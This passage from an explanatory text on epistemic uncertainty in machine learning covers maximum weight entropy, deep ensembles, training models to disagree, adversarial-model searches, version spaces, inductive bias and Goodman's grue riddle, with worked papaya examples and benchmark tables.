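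De Mathelin and colleagues argue that ordinary training habits confine these draws to a small part of the consistent set. Engineers start with small weights, typically around 0.1 in a layer of 100 neurons. Most also use weight decay, which penalizes large weights and improves accuracy. Like the usual bell-curve prior, both habits steer training away from well-fitting networks with large weights. Engineers then choose the settings that perform best on held-out data from the same source as the training data. This test can't distinguish methods that behave alike on familiar inputs, even if they differ greatly on unfamiliar ones.

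A toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes in a plane shows the effect. The networks in de Mathelin and colleagues' deep ensemble all split the plane roughly in half. They disagreed near the dividing line but agreed in the upper left and lower right corners, where there were no training data.

Networks also tend to rely on the same features of the input. *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, which starts with the features that correlate most strongly with the label because these reduce the error fastest. Other solutions lie far from the path it then follows, and training from new random starting points rarely reaches them.

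Too little data can make the problem worse. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) found abnormally low epistemic uncertainty when examples were scarce, which is when disagreement should be greatest. The paper traced this mostly to regularisation, which pulls the networks' outputs together, and proposed a loss that encourages the members of an ensemble to contradict one another. The ensembles trained to chosen likelihood levels, described earlier, also start from contradictory predictions.

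Another obstacle is that five networks take five times the memory and computation of one. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) calls it unrealistic to hold in memory more than a few copies of a model with billions of weights, and adds that diversity seems harder to obtain in larger models. Even so, the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that deep ensembles and their extensions still set the standard for the quality of uncertainty estimates.

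### Maximum weight entropy

De Mathelin and colleagues' own method, maximum weight entropy or MaxWEnt, spreads the weights as widely as the data allow. It learns a probability distribution over weights by minimising

average training loss − λ × entropy of the weight distribution

Entropy here measures how spread out the distribution is. The first term keeps the weights where they fit the data, the second pushes them apart, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The simplest version, called scaling, works as follows.

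1. Train one network in the usual way and record its weights, w̄.
2. Give each weight its own spread φₖ, close to zero at first. To draw a new network, set wₖ = w̄ₖ + φₖzₖ, where zₖ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Adjust the spreads by gradient descent, with fresh random numbers at every step.
4. Save the spreads only while the loss on validation data is no more than two standard errors above the original network's loss.
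5. For a new input, draw a number of networks, such as 50, and measure how far their predictions differ.

If the random numbers follow a normal or uniform distribution, the entropy is, up to constants, the sum of log φₖ² over all weights. For a linear model with squared loss, this gives an exact solution. Let aₖ be the amplitude of feature k, meaning its root mean square over the training data. Averaged over the random draws, the training loss is

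L(w̄) + a₁²φ₁² + a₂²φ₂² + …

where L(w̄) is the loss of the original model. Widening φₖ therefore costs aₖ²φₖ² and earns λ log φₖ². Setting the derivative with respect to φₖ² to zero gives aₖ² − λ/φₖ² = 0, and so

φₖ² = λ / aₖ²

Suppose λ is 0.01 and two features have amplitudes of 1 and 0.01. The squared spreads are 0.01 and 100, so the spreads are 0.1 and 10. Each feature adds exactly λ to the average training loss, which rises by 0.02 in total. At an input (x₁, x₂), the standard deviation of the predictions is

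√(0.1²x₁² + 10²x₂²)

This is 0.14 at a typical training input, (1, 0.01), but 10 at (1, 1), where the second feature is a hundred times its usual size. The training data hardly constrain the second weight, because it was always multiplied by a tiny feature value.

The same formula connects λ to the amount of data. A Bayesian who fits this model with noise of variance σ², a uniform prior and uncorrelated features gets a squared spread of σ²/(naₖ²) after n examples. So λ corresponds to σ²/n, and a λ of 0.01 suits 100 examples with noise of variance 1. If λ stays fixed while data accumulate, the method will overstate the statistical uncertainty, just as a fixed Rashomon tolerance does. The stopping rule in step 4 partly corrects for this, since a larger validation set gives a smaller standard error.

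When features are correlated, scaling misses some of the ways the weights can vary while still fitting the data. Suppose both features have amplitude 1 and are almost equal in every training example. Scaling gives both weights a spread of 0.1, so the predictions vary no more at the unfamiliar input (1, −1) than at the familiar one (1, 1). They should vary more at (1, −1), because the training data barely constrain predictions for inputs whose features differ.

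A second version handles this with a singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the directions in which the training data vary a lot or a little. In the example, the data have an amplitude of about 1.41 along the direction where the features rise together, and we assume it is 0.01 along the direction where one rises and the other falls. The formula now applies to these directions and gives spreads of 0.07 and 10, respectively. The standard deviation is about 0.1 at (1, 1) and 14 at (1, −1), while the average training loss still rises by 0.02. De Mathelin and colleagues prove that, in the linear case, the SVD version always has at least as much entropy as scaling for the same average loss. The SVD version takes roughly twice as long to compute.

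In a deep network, the neurons of each layer serve as the features for the next. Under an assumption about how neurons respond, the same inverse relation holds, so weights that follow a rarely active neuron spread widely. If an unfamiliar input activates that neuron strongly, the predictions scatter. The training objective in the theory rewards the sum of the logarithms of the spreads, but the experiments use the plain sum, which makes training more stable. In the linear model, this change makes φₖ proportional to 1/aₖ² instead of 1/aₖ, so the second weight in the first example would spread 10,000 times as widely as the first instead of 100 times.

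Weight diversity is only a stand-in for diverse predictions, because some changes to the weights, such as swapping two neurons along with their connections, leave the function unchanged. The entropy also applies to the average draw, so some sampled networks may fit the data too poorly to pass a strict consistency test.

### How well the wider sample detects unfamiliar inputs

De Mathelin and colleagues tested whether the method was more uncertain about unfamiliar inputs than about familiar ones. They first took eight standard data sets for predicting a number and split each along its main direction of variation. For the extrapolation test, they trained the networks on the middle half of the data and used the outer parts as unfamiliar inputs. For the interpolation test, they did the reverse.

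They then turned to counting vehicles in photographs from city traffic cameras. The unfamiliar images came from new cameras, showed a large bus blocking the view, or were taken on an afternoon when the weather had changed. The table gives AUROC, the probability that an unfamiliar input receives higher uncertainty than a familiar one.

| Method | Extrapolation | Interpolation | New cameras | Large buses | Weather |
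|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, 5 networks | 0.759 | 0.676 | 0.521 | 0.779 | 0.775 |
| MaxWEnt with scaling, 1 network | 0.776 | 0.590 | 0.512 | 0.787 | 0.773 |
| MaxWEnt with scaling, 5 networks | 0.859 | 0.714 | 0.585 | 0.805 | 0.808 |
| MaxWEnt with SVD, 1 network | 0.882 | 0.861 | 0.923 | 0.870 | 0.857 |
| MaxWEnt with SVD, 5 networks | 0.927 | 0.873 | 0.969 | 0.886 | 0.867 |

Most of the improvement comes from the SVD version. A single network with plain scaling is no better than an ensemble on most of these tests. The best method outside the MaxWEnt family scored 0.814 in extrapolation and 0.693 in interpolation. De Mathelin and colleagues ran each of the first two tests only once per data set, but gaps of this size across eight data sets are unlikely to be due to chance.

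A third test used OpenOOD, a collection of image-recognition benchmarks with more than 30 competing methods. The test used the scaling version because the SVD version did not yet work with the convolutional layers in image-recognition networks. With one network, the scaling version ranked third at spotting images of classes left out of training, second on images from similar data sets and eighth on images from very different ones. With five networks, it ranked first, first and third on the same tasks.

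But on familiar data in the first two tests, the unclipped SVD intervals were on average more than 50 times as wide as the deep ensemble's. De Mathelin and colleagues therefore recommend a first pass that uses the full spread to check whether an input is unfamiliar, and a second that makes the prediction with a clipped version, which limits how far the weights can move. With clipping, five SVD networks gave intervals about as wide as the deep ensemble's. In the extrapolation test, these intervals contained 64% of the true values on familiar data, compared with 61% for the ensemble, both far short of the 95% target.

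Detection scores are also an indirect test of epistemic uncertainty. The score in these tests was the total variance, which includes the noise each network predicted. And a high score for new cameras isn't clearly desirable, because a network trained on five cameras might count cars well on a sixth.

The weather images show that scores based on recorded labels can also mislead. Around 5:30 pm, raindrops on the lens hid many of the cars. The deep ensemble's intervals did not widen, and its counts nearly matched those of the human annotator, who could count only the visible cars. MaxWEnt's intervals widened steadily. The ensemble would probably have scored better against the recorded counts, although nobody could tell from the images how many cars there were.

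### Training models to disagree

Another strategy is to search directly for hypotheses that disagree. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives an example in which every training photograph of a cow has grass in the background and every photograph of a camel has sand. A hypothesis that classifies by the animal and one that classifies by the background both fit this data perfectly. They give different answers for a cow on sand, so photographs of cows on sand would reveal the disagreement even without labels.

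Their method trains one network with several output heads, each of which acts as a hypothesis. The training objective adds three terms:

loss on labelled data + λ₁ × dependence between heads + λ₂ × imbalance

The second term is the mutual information between each pair of heads' predictions on the unlabelled images. The third term keeps a head from giving them all the same label. Lee and colleagues chose mutual information because rewarding opposite answers can fail. A head that always reverses another head's answer disagrees with it completely but still uses the same feature. Knowing one head's answer then reveals the other's, so their mutual information is as high as for two identical heads.

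On a toy problem in two dimensions, 20 heads restricted to straight-line boundaries covered the whole range of lines consistent with the data. A harder test used photographs in which every training image of a waterbird had a water background and every training image of a landbird had a land background. Lee and colleagues trained two heads and kept the one that did better on 16 labelled test images. Its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it classified worst was 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two. Adding the same selection step to the ordinary ensemble raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, so neither of its members had learned a good hypothesis.

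Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained separate models one after another. The first model trains normally. The second minimises its training loss plus a weight α times its agreement with the first on unlabelled inputs. With two classes, and with p₁ and p₂ as the probabilities that the models give to the first class, the agreement is

−log[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂]

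The expression in brackets is the probability that labels drawn from the two models differ. If both models give the class a probability of 0.9, the agreement is 1.71. If the second gives it 0.1 instead, the agreement falls to 0.20.

They proved that this works in a simple case. Suppose colour and shape both predict the label perfectly in the training data, and the first model uses only colour. If the unlabelled data contain all the combinations missing from training, the best second model uses only shape.

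The choice of unlabelled data matters a lot in practice. In two of their tasks, each image joined a handwritten digit to a second picture. Both halves predicted the label in the training data, but only the second picture did in the test data. The third task was to find tumours in tissue images from a new hospital. The table shows the test accuracy, in per cent, of the better of two models.

| Task | Ordinary training | Disagreement on unlabelled test images | Disagreement on other unlabelled images |
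|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and item of clothing | 52.9 | 94.8 | 89.0 |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0 | 73.3 | 58.0 |
| Tumours | 80.3 | 93.1 | 88.8 |

Pagliardini and colleagues explain that the method can fail if the unlabelled images chosen are easy to tell apart from the training images. The second model can then learn to recognise the unlabelled images and disagree with the first model only on those, which satisfies the objective without finding a new way to classify the training images.

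They also checked the effect on uncertainty. Four models learned five classes of photographs, with five other classes as the unlabelled images, and then classified pictures from a third data set. An ordinary ensemble often gave its chosen class a probability above 0.9, although none of its classes was right. The models trained to disagree mostly gave probabilities below 0.7. On familiar classes, their accuracy was 91.2%, compared with 92% for the ordinary ensemble.

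Later work has tried to do without a separate unlabelled data set. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) adapts the same objective to use only the training data. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) creates unfamiliar inputs by blurring each training image with a probability of 0.3. The heads learn the correct labels on the clean images, while the objective trains them to disagree on the blurred ones. This works only if the blurred images resemble the unfamiliar inputs that matter.

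A count of disagreements is hard to maximise, so researchers use a smooth formula as the disagreement term instead. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) proves that formulas from earlier work are not Bayes consistent, so even optimising them perfectly does not guarantee the greatest possible disagreement. A search that uses one may miss the most extreme consistent hypotheses.

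These methods look for the ends of the prediction set, so the natural measure of uncertainty is the width of the range. Variance and mutual information are harder to interpret because they depend on the number of models and on how strongly the objective rewarded disagreement. Rewarding disagreement can also worsen the fit to the data, so each model still needs to pass the consistency test after training.

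### Searching for one dissenter at a time

Schweighofer and colleagues made the search specific to each new input. They start with a trained reference network with weights w and look for other weights w̃ that change its prediction at x as much as possible while still explaining the training data:

maximise D(p_w(x), p_w̃(x)) subject to log p(w | D) − log p(w̃ | D) ≤ γ

Here D(·, ·) measures the distance between two predictions, and the D after the bar is the training data. The method, called QUAM, searches for networks that meet the constraint but predict something clearly different, which are called adversarial models. It runs one search per class, pushing the prediction towards that class, because undirected searches kept finding the same alternative. It then averages the disagreement over all the networks found along the way, giving more weight to those that fit better.

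With a uniform prior, the constraint defines a likelihood cut, allowing only networks whose likelihood is at least e^(−γ) times the reference network's. But the published algorithm compares average training losses, not total log-posteriors. For log loss with n training examples, this makes the tolerance on the total log-likelihood n times as large, so the search explores a Rashomon set with a fixed tolerance on average loss.

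On the two crescents, QUAM came closest to a very computationally intensive sampling method that served as the ground truth, and it found the uncertainty in the far corners that deep ensembles missed. The researchers also tested it on ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes, changing only the network's last layer. The table gives AUROC for three tasks: detecting ImageNet-O, images of unknown classes chosen to fool classifiers; detecting ImageNet-A, difficult images of known classes; and detecting the reference network's own mistakes.

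| Task | Reference network's own entropy | Ensemble of last layers | Ensemble of whole networks | QUAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O | 0.626 | 0.562 | 0.709 | 0.753 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.792 | 0.686 | 0.874 | 0.872 |
| Mistakes | 0.867 | 0.657 | 0.780 | 0.904 |

The two last-layer methods make the most informative comparison, because they search the same space. Retraining the last layer from new starting points did worst on every task, while a directed search of that layer did best on two of the three tasks and nearly best on the other. Retraining did worse because training the last layer is a convex problem when the earlier layers stay fixed, so different starting points lead towards the same solution. Other solutions around it also fit the data well, but ordinary training does not search for them.

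The search has to start again for every new input. Even so, Schweighofer and colleagues point out that running QUAM on all of ImageNet-O and ImageNet-A took less computation than training one more member of a deep ensemble.

A deeper difficulty is that a network flexible enough to memorise the training data can usually memorise one more example with an invented label at x. An unlimited search would therefore find maximum disagreement at almost every new input, whether or not it resembles the training data. QUAM is useful because its search is limited, for instance to the last layer, where two inputs with nearly the same internal representation must get nearly the same prediction. De Mathelin and colleagues accept the corresponding result for their own method. If a network in the hypothesis space fits the data and predicts a huge value just outside them, they see no reason to exclude it without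 further assumptions. Clipping the weights is one way to add such an assumption, because it makes the hypothesis space smaller.

### When agreement and disagreement come from training

An ensemble's disagreement can also be unrelated to what the data leave open. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Robin Young proves this for two opposite situations.

The first involves a hidden switch that is equally likely to be on or off. All training inputs come from region 0, where labels are fair coin tosses whatever the switch does. In region 1, the label matches the switch 90% of the time. The training data therefore reveal nothing about the switch, and a learner asked about region 1 has two hypotheses left, which give a label of 1 probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. Their mutual information is 0.368 nats, or 0.53 bits, however many examples arrive from region 0. (Young uses the same example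 to prove that epistemic uncertainty need not shrink with more data.)

Young considers networks trained on many simulated problems of this kind, with the switch sometimes on and sometimes off. The single prediction with the lowest expected log loss in region 1 is 0.5, the average of the two hypotheses. If training succeeds, every member of the ensemble converges to 0.5, so the disagreement falls to zero. In the experiment, eight small networks had an estimated epistemic uncertainty of 0.231 nats early in training. After 3,000 times as much training, the estimate was 0.00035 nats, while the true value was still 0.368.

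The theorem requires that the networks can represent the best averaged prediction, that this prediction is the only minimum of the expected loss, and that training finds it from every starting point. These conditions suit the now common technique of training networks to make predictions from whole data sets. They don't describe an ordinary deep ensemble trained once on labels from region 0, because its loss doesn't depend on its predictions in region 1. The result also doesn't count against defining epistemic uncertainty as disagreement among hypotheses. In the theorem's setting, each member has already averaged over the two hypotheses, so all the members make the same prediction. An ensemble with half its members predicting 0.1 and half predicting 0.9 would give the right value.

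The second theorem's setting is closer to an ordinary ensemble. It consists of linear models with more weights than training examples, trained on noiseless labels by gradient descent from random starting weights with standard deviation α. Suppose there is one training example, with input (1, 0) and label 1. Training moves the first weight to 1 but doesn't change the second, because the second input value is zero. At the new input (1, 2), each model predicts 1 plus twice its second weight, so the standard deviation of the predictions is 2α.

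In general, the variance of the predictions at x is

α²‖P x‖²

where P x is the part of x at right angles to every training input. If the true weights come from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, the correct posterior variance is τ²‖P x‖². The ensemble is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², and α is a setting that engineers choose to make training work well. Young confirmed the formula with ensembles of 256 models, each with 60 weights and 20 training examples. Over a more than hundredfold range of α, the median error was 1.9%, and the ensemble matched the true uncertainty only where α happened to equal τ.

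This makes precise de Mathelin and colleagues' criticism of small starting weights. But the ensemble is wrong by the same factor at every input, so it still ranks inputs correctly. It would score perfectly on a detection test based on AUROC, but it would not help anyone who needs to know how large the error could be.

Practical ensembles meet neither set of assumptions exactly, because training stops early, the networks are nonlinear, and the labels contain noise. Young describes them as lying between the two cases. Weight decay moves them towards agreement. In the linear model, it pulls the weights that the data don't constrain towards zero, so the loss has a single minimum, which every fully trained member reaches. The members then agree even though the data don't determine which hypothesis is correct.

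*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found evidence of this kind of agreement in real networks that process data about connected objects, such as the sensors on a road system. Independently trained ensemble members learned very similar functions. They still agreed when the inputs shifted and their errors grew, and using an ensemble there improved the log loss by less than 3%. On one traffic data set, a different kind of model had a better log loss and much higher estimates of epistemic uncertainty, so the ensemble's agreement was unjustified.

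*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) defends deep ensembles by redefining what they measure. It replaces the posterior in the mutual-information formula with a distribution over fitted networks, and treats a deep ensemble as capturing the part of the uncertainty that comes from random training. Under that definition, the measured uncertainty is expected to depend on the training procedure. The defence doesn't work under the definition used here, because the data and the notion of consistency determine which hypotheses are consistent, and random training is only a way to search for them.

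The second case can be repaired. As Young notes, Osband and colleagues had shown that an ensemble can produce genuine posterior samples if its starting weights are drawn from the prior and training keeps each member anchored to its starting weights. The engineer then has to choose a sensible prior for the problem. In de Mathelin and colleagues' tests on eight data sets, anchored networks with settings chosen on familiar data scored 0.758 in extrapolation and 0.689 in interpolation, almost the same as an ordinary deep ensemble.

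## What the hypothesis space and the location of the data leave undecided

The training data, the definition of consistency and the hypothesis space determine which hypotheses are consistent. A more thorough search only finds more of them. Changing the hypothesis space can settle or reopen a question without new data, so the space deserves as much attention as the test.

### The same data in larger spaces

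Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with positive and negative examples in a plane. Each hypothesis is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, and it labels the points inside it positive. The rectangles that fit the examples all label one new point positive and another negative, but they disagree about a third. If the rectangles may be tilted, they disagree about all three. In a second illustration, every straight boundary that fits the data gives a new point the same label, but some quadratic boundaries that fit give it the other label.

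Under exact agreement, enlarging the hypothesis space never removes a hypothesis from the version space, so a prediction set can gain labels but not lose them. With the papayas of data set A, this happens quickly. A rule flips wherever its prediction changes between neighbouring grades of softness. The threshold rules flip at most once, from "not tasty" to "tasty".

| Rules admitted | Rules in the space | Rules that fit data set A | Grades in dispute | Share predicting "tasty" at softness 3 |
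|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 11 | 4 | 5, 6, 7 | 0 |
| Up to two flips, in either direction | 92 | 8 | 1, 5, 6, 7 | 0 |
| Up to three flips | 260 | 20 | 1, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 0.2 |
| Every possible labelling | 1,024 | 64 | 1, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 0.5 |

With three flips, softness 3 no longer has a definite answer. The same thing happened with data set B when the newcomer tolerated one more error. This time hypotheses must still match the data exactly, so the larger space alone makes the answer uncertain.

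### Every labelling admitted

In the last row, the rules split evenly at every grade the newcomer has not tasted. This holds for any finite set of inputs, and Mitchell's chapter gives a short proof. Take an unseen input x and any hypothesis h that fits the data. Let h′ be the rule that gives x the opposite label and agrees with h everywhere else. The space contains every labelling, so it contains h′, and h′ fits the data because the data do not include x. The consistent hypotheses therefore come in pairs that disagree at x, so exactly half of them predict each label.

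In Mitchell's water-sport example, there are 96 possible days and 2⁹⁶ (about 8 × 10²⁸) ways to label them, of which the original hypothesis space contained only 973. After the four training days, 2⁹² labellings still fit. Half of those label any given one of the other 92 days as enjoyed, and half don't. They range from the most specific, which accepts only the days Aldo is known to have enjoyed, to the most general, which rejects only the one he is known to have disliked. The learner would have to see all 96 days to identify the right labelling.

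Epistemic uncertainty, measured by disagreement, is then zero at the training inputs and at its maximum everywhere else. The newcomer is as uncertain about a papaya that closely resembles dozens already tasted as about one that resembles none of them. Rules that predict numbers have the same problem, which is why the set-membership methods had to assume a limit on the slope.

Mitchell concludes that a learner without prior assumptions has no rational basis for classifying anything it has not seen. He calls the necessary assumptions the learner's inductive bias, and defines it as a minimal set of assumptions from which, together with the data, all the learner's answers follow deductively. He compares three learners. Suppose each has seen the four training days and must judge a sunny, warm day with a light wind:

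- A learner that only memorises examples has no bias. It gives no answer, because this day is new.
- A learner that answers when the whole version space agrees assumes that the space contains the truth. It gives no answer either, because the six surviving rules split three against three.
- A learner that always uses the most specific consistent rule also assumes that Aldo dislikes a day unless its other knowledge implies otherwise. It answers that he will not enjoy this one.

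Stronger assumptions produce more answers, but the answers are only as good as the assumptions.

A bias can also rank hypotheses without excluding any. A newcomer who admits all 1,024 labellings but gives more prior probability to those with fewer flips will lean towards "not tasty" at softness 3, because "tasty" there requires two extra flips. The prediction set still contains both labels, so the lean comes entirely from the prior.

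### Green and grue

It is hard to restrict the space by inspecting the hypotheses and discarding the contrived ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains a riddle by the philosopher that shows why. Given some future date, a thing is "grue" if someone examines it before that date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue.

Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the records equally well, but they give different predictions for the first emerald examined after the date. The grue hypothesis resembles the rule h′ in Mitchell's proof, since it matches its rival on every training example and contradicts it on new ones. No definition of consistency based only on fit can separate the two hypotheses.

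One reply, which the encyclopedia associates with Rudolf Carnap, is to exclude "grue" because its definition mentions a date. Goodman answered with a second invented word, "bleen", which applies to blue things examined before the date and to green things otherwise. Someone whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green", because a green thing is grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. The two languages are symmetrical, so the form of a definition cannot show which hypotheses are contrived. Uniform priors have a similar weakness, because they change with the description of the problem.

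Goodman's own solution is entrenchment. People have used "green" in far more past predictions than "grue", so the green hypothesis overrides its rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as an account of how people choose predicates, not as an ultimate justification for the choice. Entrenchment gives a learner reasonable guidance on subjects that people have described for centuries, but little on the readings of a new kind of sensor.

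### Unanimous and wrong

Restricting the hypothesis space risks excluding the true rule, which is called misspecification. Suppose papayas are tasty from softness 5 to 8 and have spoiled by 9, and the newcomer has tasted papayas of softness 2, 4, 5 and 8. Only threshold 4 fits, and it wrongly predicts "tasty" at 9 and 10. The measured epistemic uncertainty is still zero at every grade, because no other threshold fits the data. In the space of rules with up to two flips, four rules would fit, and they would disagree at 1, 9 and 10.

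Mitchell writes that a version-space learner is certain to misclassify some inputs if its space does not contain the truth. This holds for any single rule from the space, but a learner that declines to classify inputs on which the rules that fit the data disagree may make no errors. If the truth behind data set A were that papayas of softness 5 and 7 are tasty and those of softness 6 are not, no threshold would be right about all three. Thresholds 4 to 7 would still disagree at exactly those three grades and be right about all the others. Rules from a misspecified space can therefore agree on a correct answer, but their agreement is not evidence that the answer is correct.

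Hypotheses that output probabilities can be just as misleading. Suppose half of the island's papayas are yellow, with a 90% chance of being tasty, and half are green, with a 10% chance. The newcomer ignores colour and assumes every papaya has the same chance. After 10,000 papayas, half of them tasty, the hypotheses that pass the likelihood cut at 0.147 put that chance between about 0.49 and 0.51. The newcomer would conclude that there is almost nothing left to learn and that taste is nearly pure chance, although the estimate is wrong by about 0.4 for every papaya.

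Jiménez and colleagues split a learner's expected loss into the randomness of the labels, a bias and a variance. If the learner were trained many times, on different samples and with different random seeds, its predictions would scatter around an average. The variance measures that scatter, and the bias measures how far the average lies from the true probabilities. Ensembles and Bayesian networks estimate parts of the variance, but they cannot estimate the bias because that would require knowing the true probabilities.

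The bias has two parts. Approximation error arises when even the best hypothesis in the space is wrong. Estimation bias arises when limited data or regularisation prevents training from reaching that hypothesis, as happened with the hard-to-learn curve in the experiment.

Such a bias also inflates the estimate of noise. Suppose a network predicts both a mean and a variance, and regularisation holds its mean at 3 where the true mean is 5 and the noise has variance 1. The variance that best fits the labels is then

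1 + (5 − 3)² = 5

If every member of an ensemble makes this mistake, the aleatoric estimate is 5 and the epistemic estimate is 0.

*Can we trust our models?* (2026) replies that a model can still be trustworthy locally if it is epistemically calibrated, and proves that the spread of such a model's predictions cannot encode bias. But it defines bias differently from Jiménez and colleagues. They compare a prediction with the true probability for that particular input, whereas the reply averages over the cases that receive the same prediction. The newcomer's estimate of 0.5 is unbiased by the second standard because half of all papayas are tasty. That is good enough for someone who buys papayas at random, but not for someone who buys only green ones.

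### Larger spaces, empty sets and several spaces

Hüllermeier and Waegeman warn that uncertainty about which hypothesis is right tends to be high with very flexible methods such as neural networks, especially when data are sparse, so the obvious remedy of a larger hypothesis space has a drawback.

A standard bound gives an idea of the cost. Cuzzolin (2024), in *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty*, reviews it for a finite space that contains a perfect rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis that fits all n training examples has a risk of at most

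[log |H| + log(1/δ)] / n

where |H| is the number of hypotheses and the logarithms are natural. To guarantee a risk of at most 5% with 95% confidence, the formula requires 198 examples for Mitchell's 973 rules and 1,391 for all 2⁹⁶ labellings. Since there are only 96 different days, a learner with the unrestricted space would mostly be memorising them.

No hypothesis space covers every possible surprise, either. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the examples of a coin that someone secretly replaces between tosses and a new rule that makes some tosses "invalid", an outcome that none of the hypotheses includes.

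Another remedy is to keep the small space and check whether the consistent set is empty. This check works when consistency means exact agreement with the data or agreement within known error bounds. It does not work with a Rashomon set or a likelihood cut, because these always include the best hypothesis in the space, however badly it fits.

The warning also depends on where the data lie. In the spoiled papaya example, threshold 4 would fit any number of papayas the newcomer tasted with a softness of 8 or less, but a single papaya of softness 9 or 10 would leave the version space empty.

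A learner could also consider several hypothesis spaces. Gordon and desJardins treat the choice of a bias as a search problem, so that a program can look for a suitable bias instead of using the one its designer built in. If the program settles on one space, its uncertainty estimate leaves out any disagreement between that space and the others. If it keeps every hypothesis that fits the data exactly, from any of the spaces, the result is the same as for a single space that combines them. The learner then has a larger space, with the drawbacks that brings, and still has to decide which spaces to include.

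### Data from one region

Epistemic uncertainty can remain even if the hypothesis space contains the truth and the data are unlimited. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves this with a noiseless version of the hidden-switch example. As before, the switch is equally likely to be on or off, and all training inputs come from region 0, where the labels are fair coin tosses. The learner has to predict a label in region 1, where the label is now always 1 if the switch is on and 0 if it is off.

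There are two hypotheses, one for each position of the switch. Both give any sequence of n training labels the probability (1/2)ⁿ, so their relative likelihoods are always 1 and their posteriors stay at 1/2. In region 1, one hypothesis gives label 0 probability 1, and the other gives label 1 probability 1. The mutual information between the label there and the hypothesis is therefore 1 bit before the first training example and still 1 bit after a million. None of this uncertainty is aleatoric, because anyone who knew the position of the switch could predict the label with certainty. A single observation from region 1 would reveal the position and remove the uncertainty.

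Grue has the same structure, with the chosen date as the border between the regions, but most people would give the grue hypothesis a very low prior. If one position of the switch had a prior of 0.99, the mutual information would be only 0.08 bits, however many examples arrived from region 0. The width of the prediction interval would still be 1.

Young also calculates how quickly different data reduce the uncertainty when the labels in region 1 match the switch only 90% of the time. Ten observations from region 1 lower it from 0.53 to below 0.01 bits on average.

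Having a few training examples from region 1, instead of none, changes little at first. If one example in a thousand comes from region 1, the uncertainty eventually falls towards zero, but Young's bound shows that at least a quarter of it remains, on average, after 781 examples. At that point, the expected number of examples from region 1 is still less than one.

More data from the familiar region can increase epistemic uncertainty. In one of Young's experiments, the hypotheses describe random smooth curves that behave identically between −3 and 3, where all the data lie, but vary by different amounts outside. At an input of 4, the average mutual information rose by about 25%, from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats, as the number of examples grew from 2 to 32. This is probably because the added examples determine the curve more precisely near the edge of the interval, which makes the difference between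 the hypotheses more apparent just beyond it. The effect is small and weakens farther from the interval.

### A measure and a definition in conflict

Young uses the noiseless example to prove that two common statements about epistemic uncertainty cannot both be true:

- Epistemic uncertainty equals the mutual information between the hypothesis and the outcome.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the part of the uncertainty that vanishes with more training data.

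The whole bit of uncertainty in region 1 is epistemic under the first statement, but none of it is under the second, because no amount of training data removes it. If all uncertainty is either epistemic or aleatoric, the bit is aleatoric under the second statement. This contradicts the fact that the aleatoric part is zero, since the label is certain once the position of the switch is known.

The proof uses mutual information, but the conflict does not depend on that choice, because interval width and variance are also at their maximum in region 1 and stay there. The second statement therefore cannot hold under a definition based on disagreement. It already fails under De Mathelin and colleagues' version, in which the out-of-distribution source can stay large however much data arrives.

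Young proposes three categories instead of two: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more data from the same source would remove, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source would remove.

### When the predictions converge

The proof of the bound that Cuzzolin reviews also shows when the version space settles a prediction. A hypothesis with risk r fits n independent examples with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows unless r is zero. When the hypothesis space is finite and contains the truth, and the labels have no noise, the surviving hypotheses therefore eventually agree at x if every hypothesis that is wrong at x is also wrong on some inputs that the training source supplies. If even one hypothesis is wrong at x but right on every input the source supplies, more data from that source will not remove the disagreement at x.

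Suppose the true threshold is 5 and all ten grades of softness are equally common. Thresholds 4 and 6 are each wrong about one grade, so each fits 50 examples with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The chance that at least one wrong threshold fits all 50 is about 1%. But if the market never sells papayas of softness 5, threshold 4 will fit every example, no matter how many we collect. The bound still holds, because it limits the average error on papayas from the market, and threshold 4 makes no errors on those.

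Cuzzolin tries to extend the bound to training and test data that may come from different distributions in a known credal set. The original proof fails there because a rule that is perfect under one distribution may make mistakes under another. He suggests assuming that every distribution in the set has its own perfect rule, which guarantees that some rule fits the training data. But that rule may still be wrong about the test data. For example, "All emeralds are grue" is perfect for emeralds examined before the date but wrong about green ones first examined after it.

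Predictions can converge even if the data do not identify a network's weights. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, studies networks with one hidden layer. If such a network has more hidden neurons than it needs, two of them can split one neuron's contribution in any proportion without changing the network's function or the usual penalty for large weights.

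Rügamer counts the leftover uncertainty about the weights as epistemic, but all the weights that remain possible express the same rule. In Young's example, two different rules fit the data, and the prediction depends on which one is chosen.

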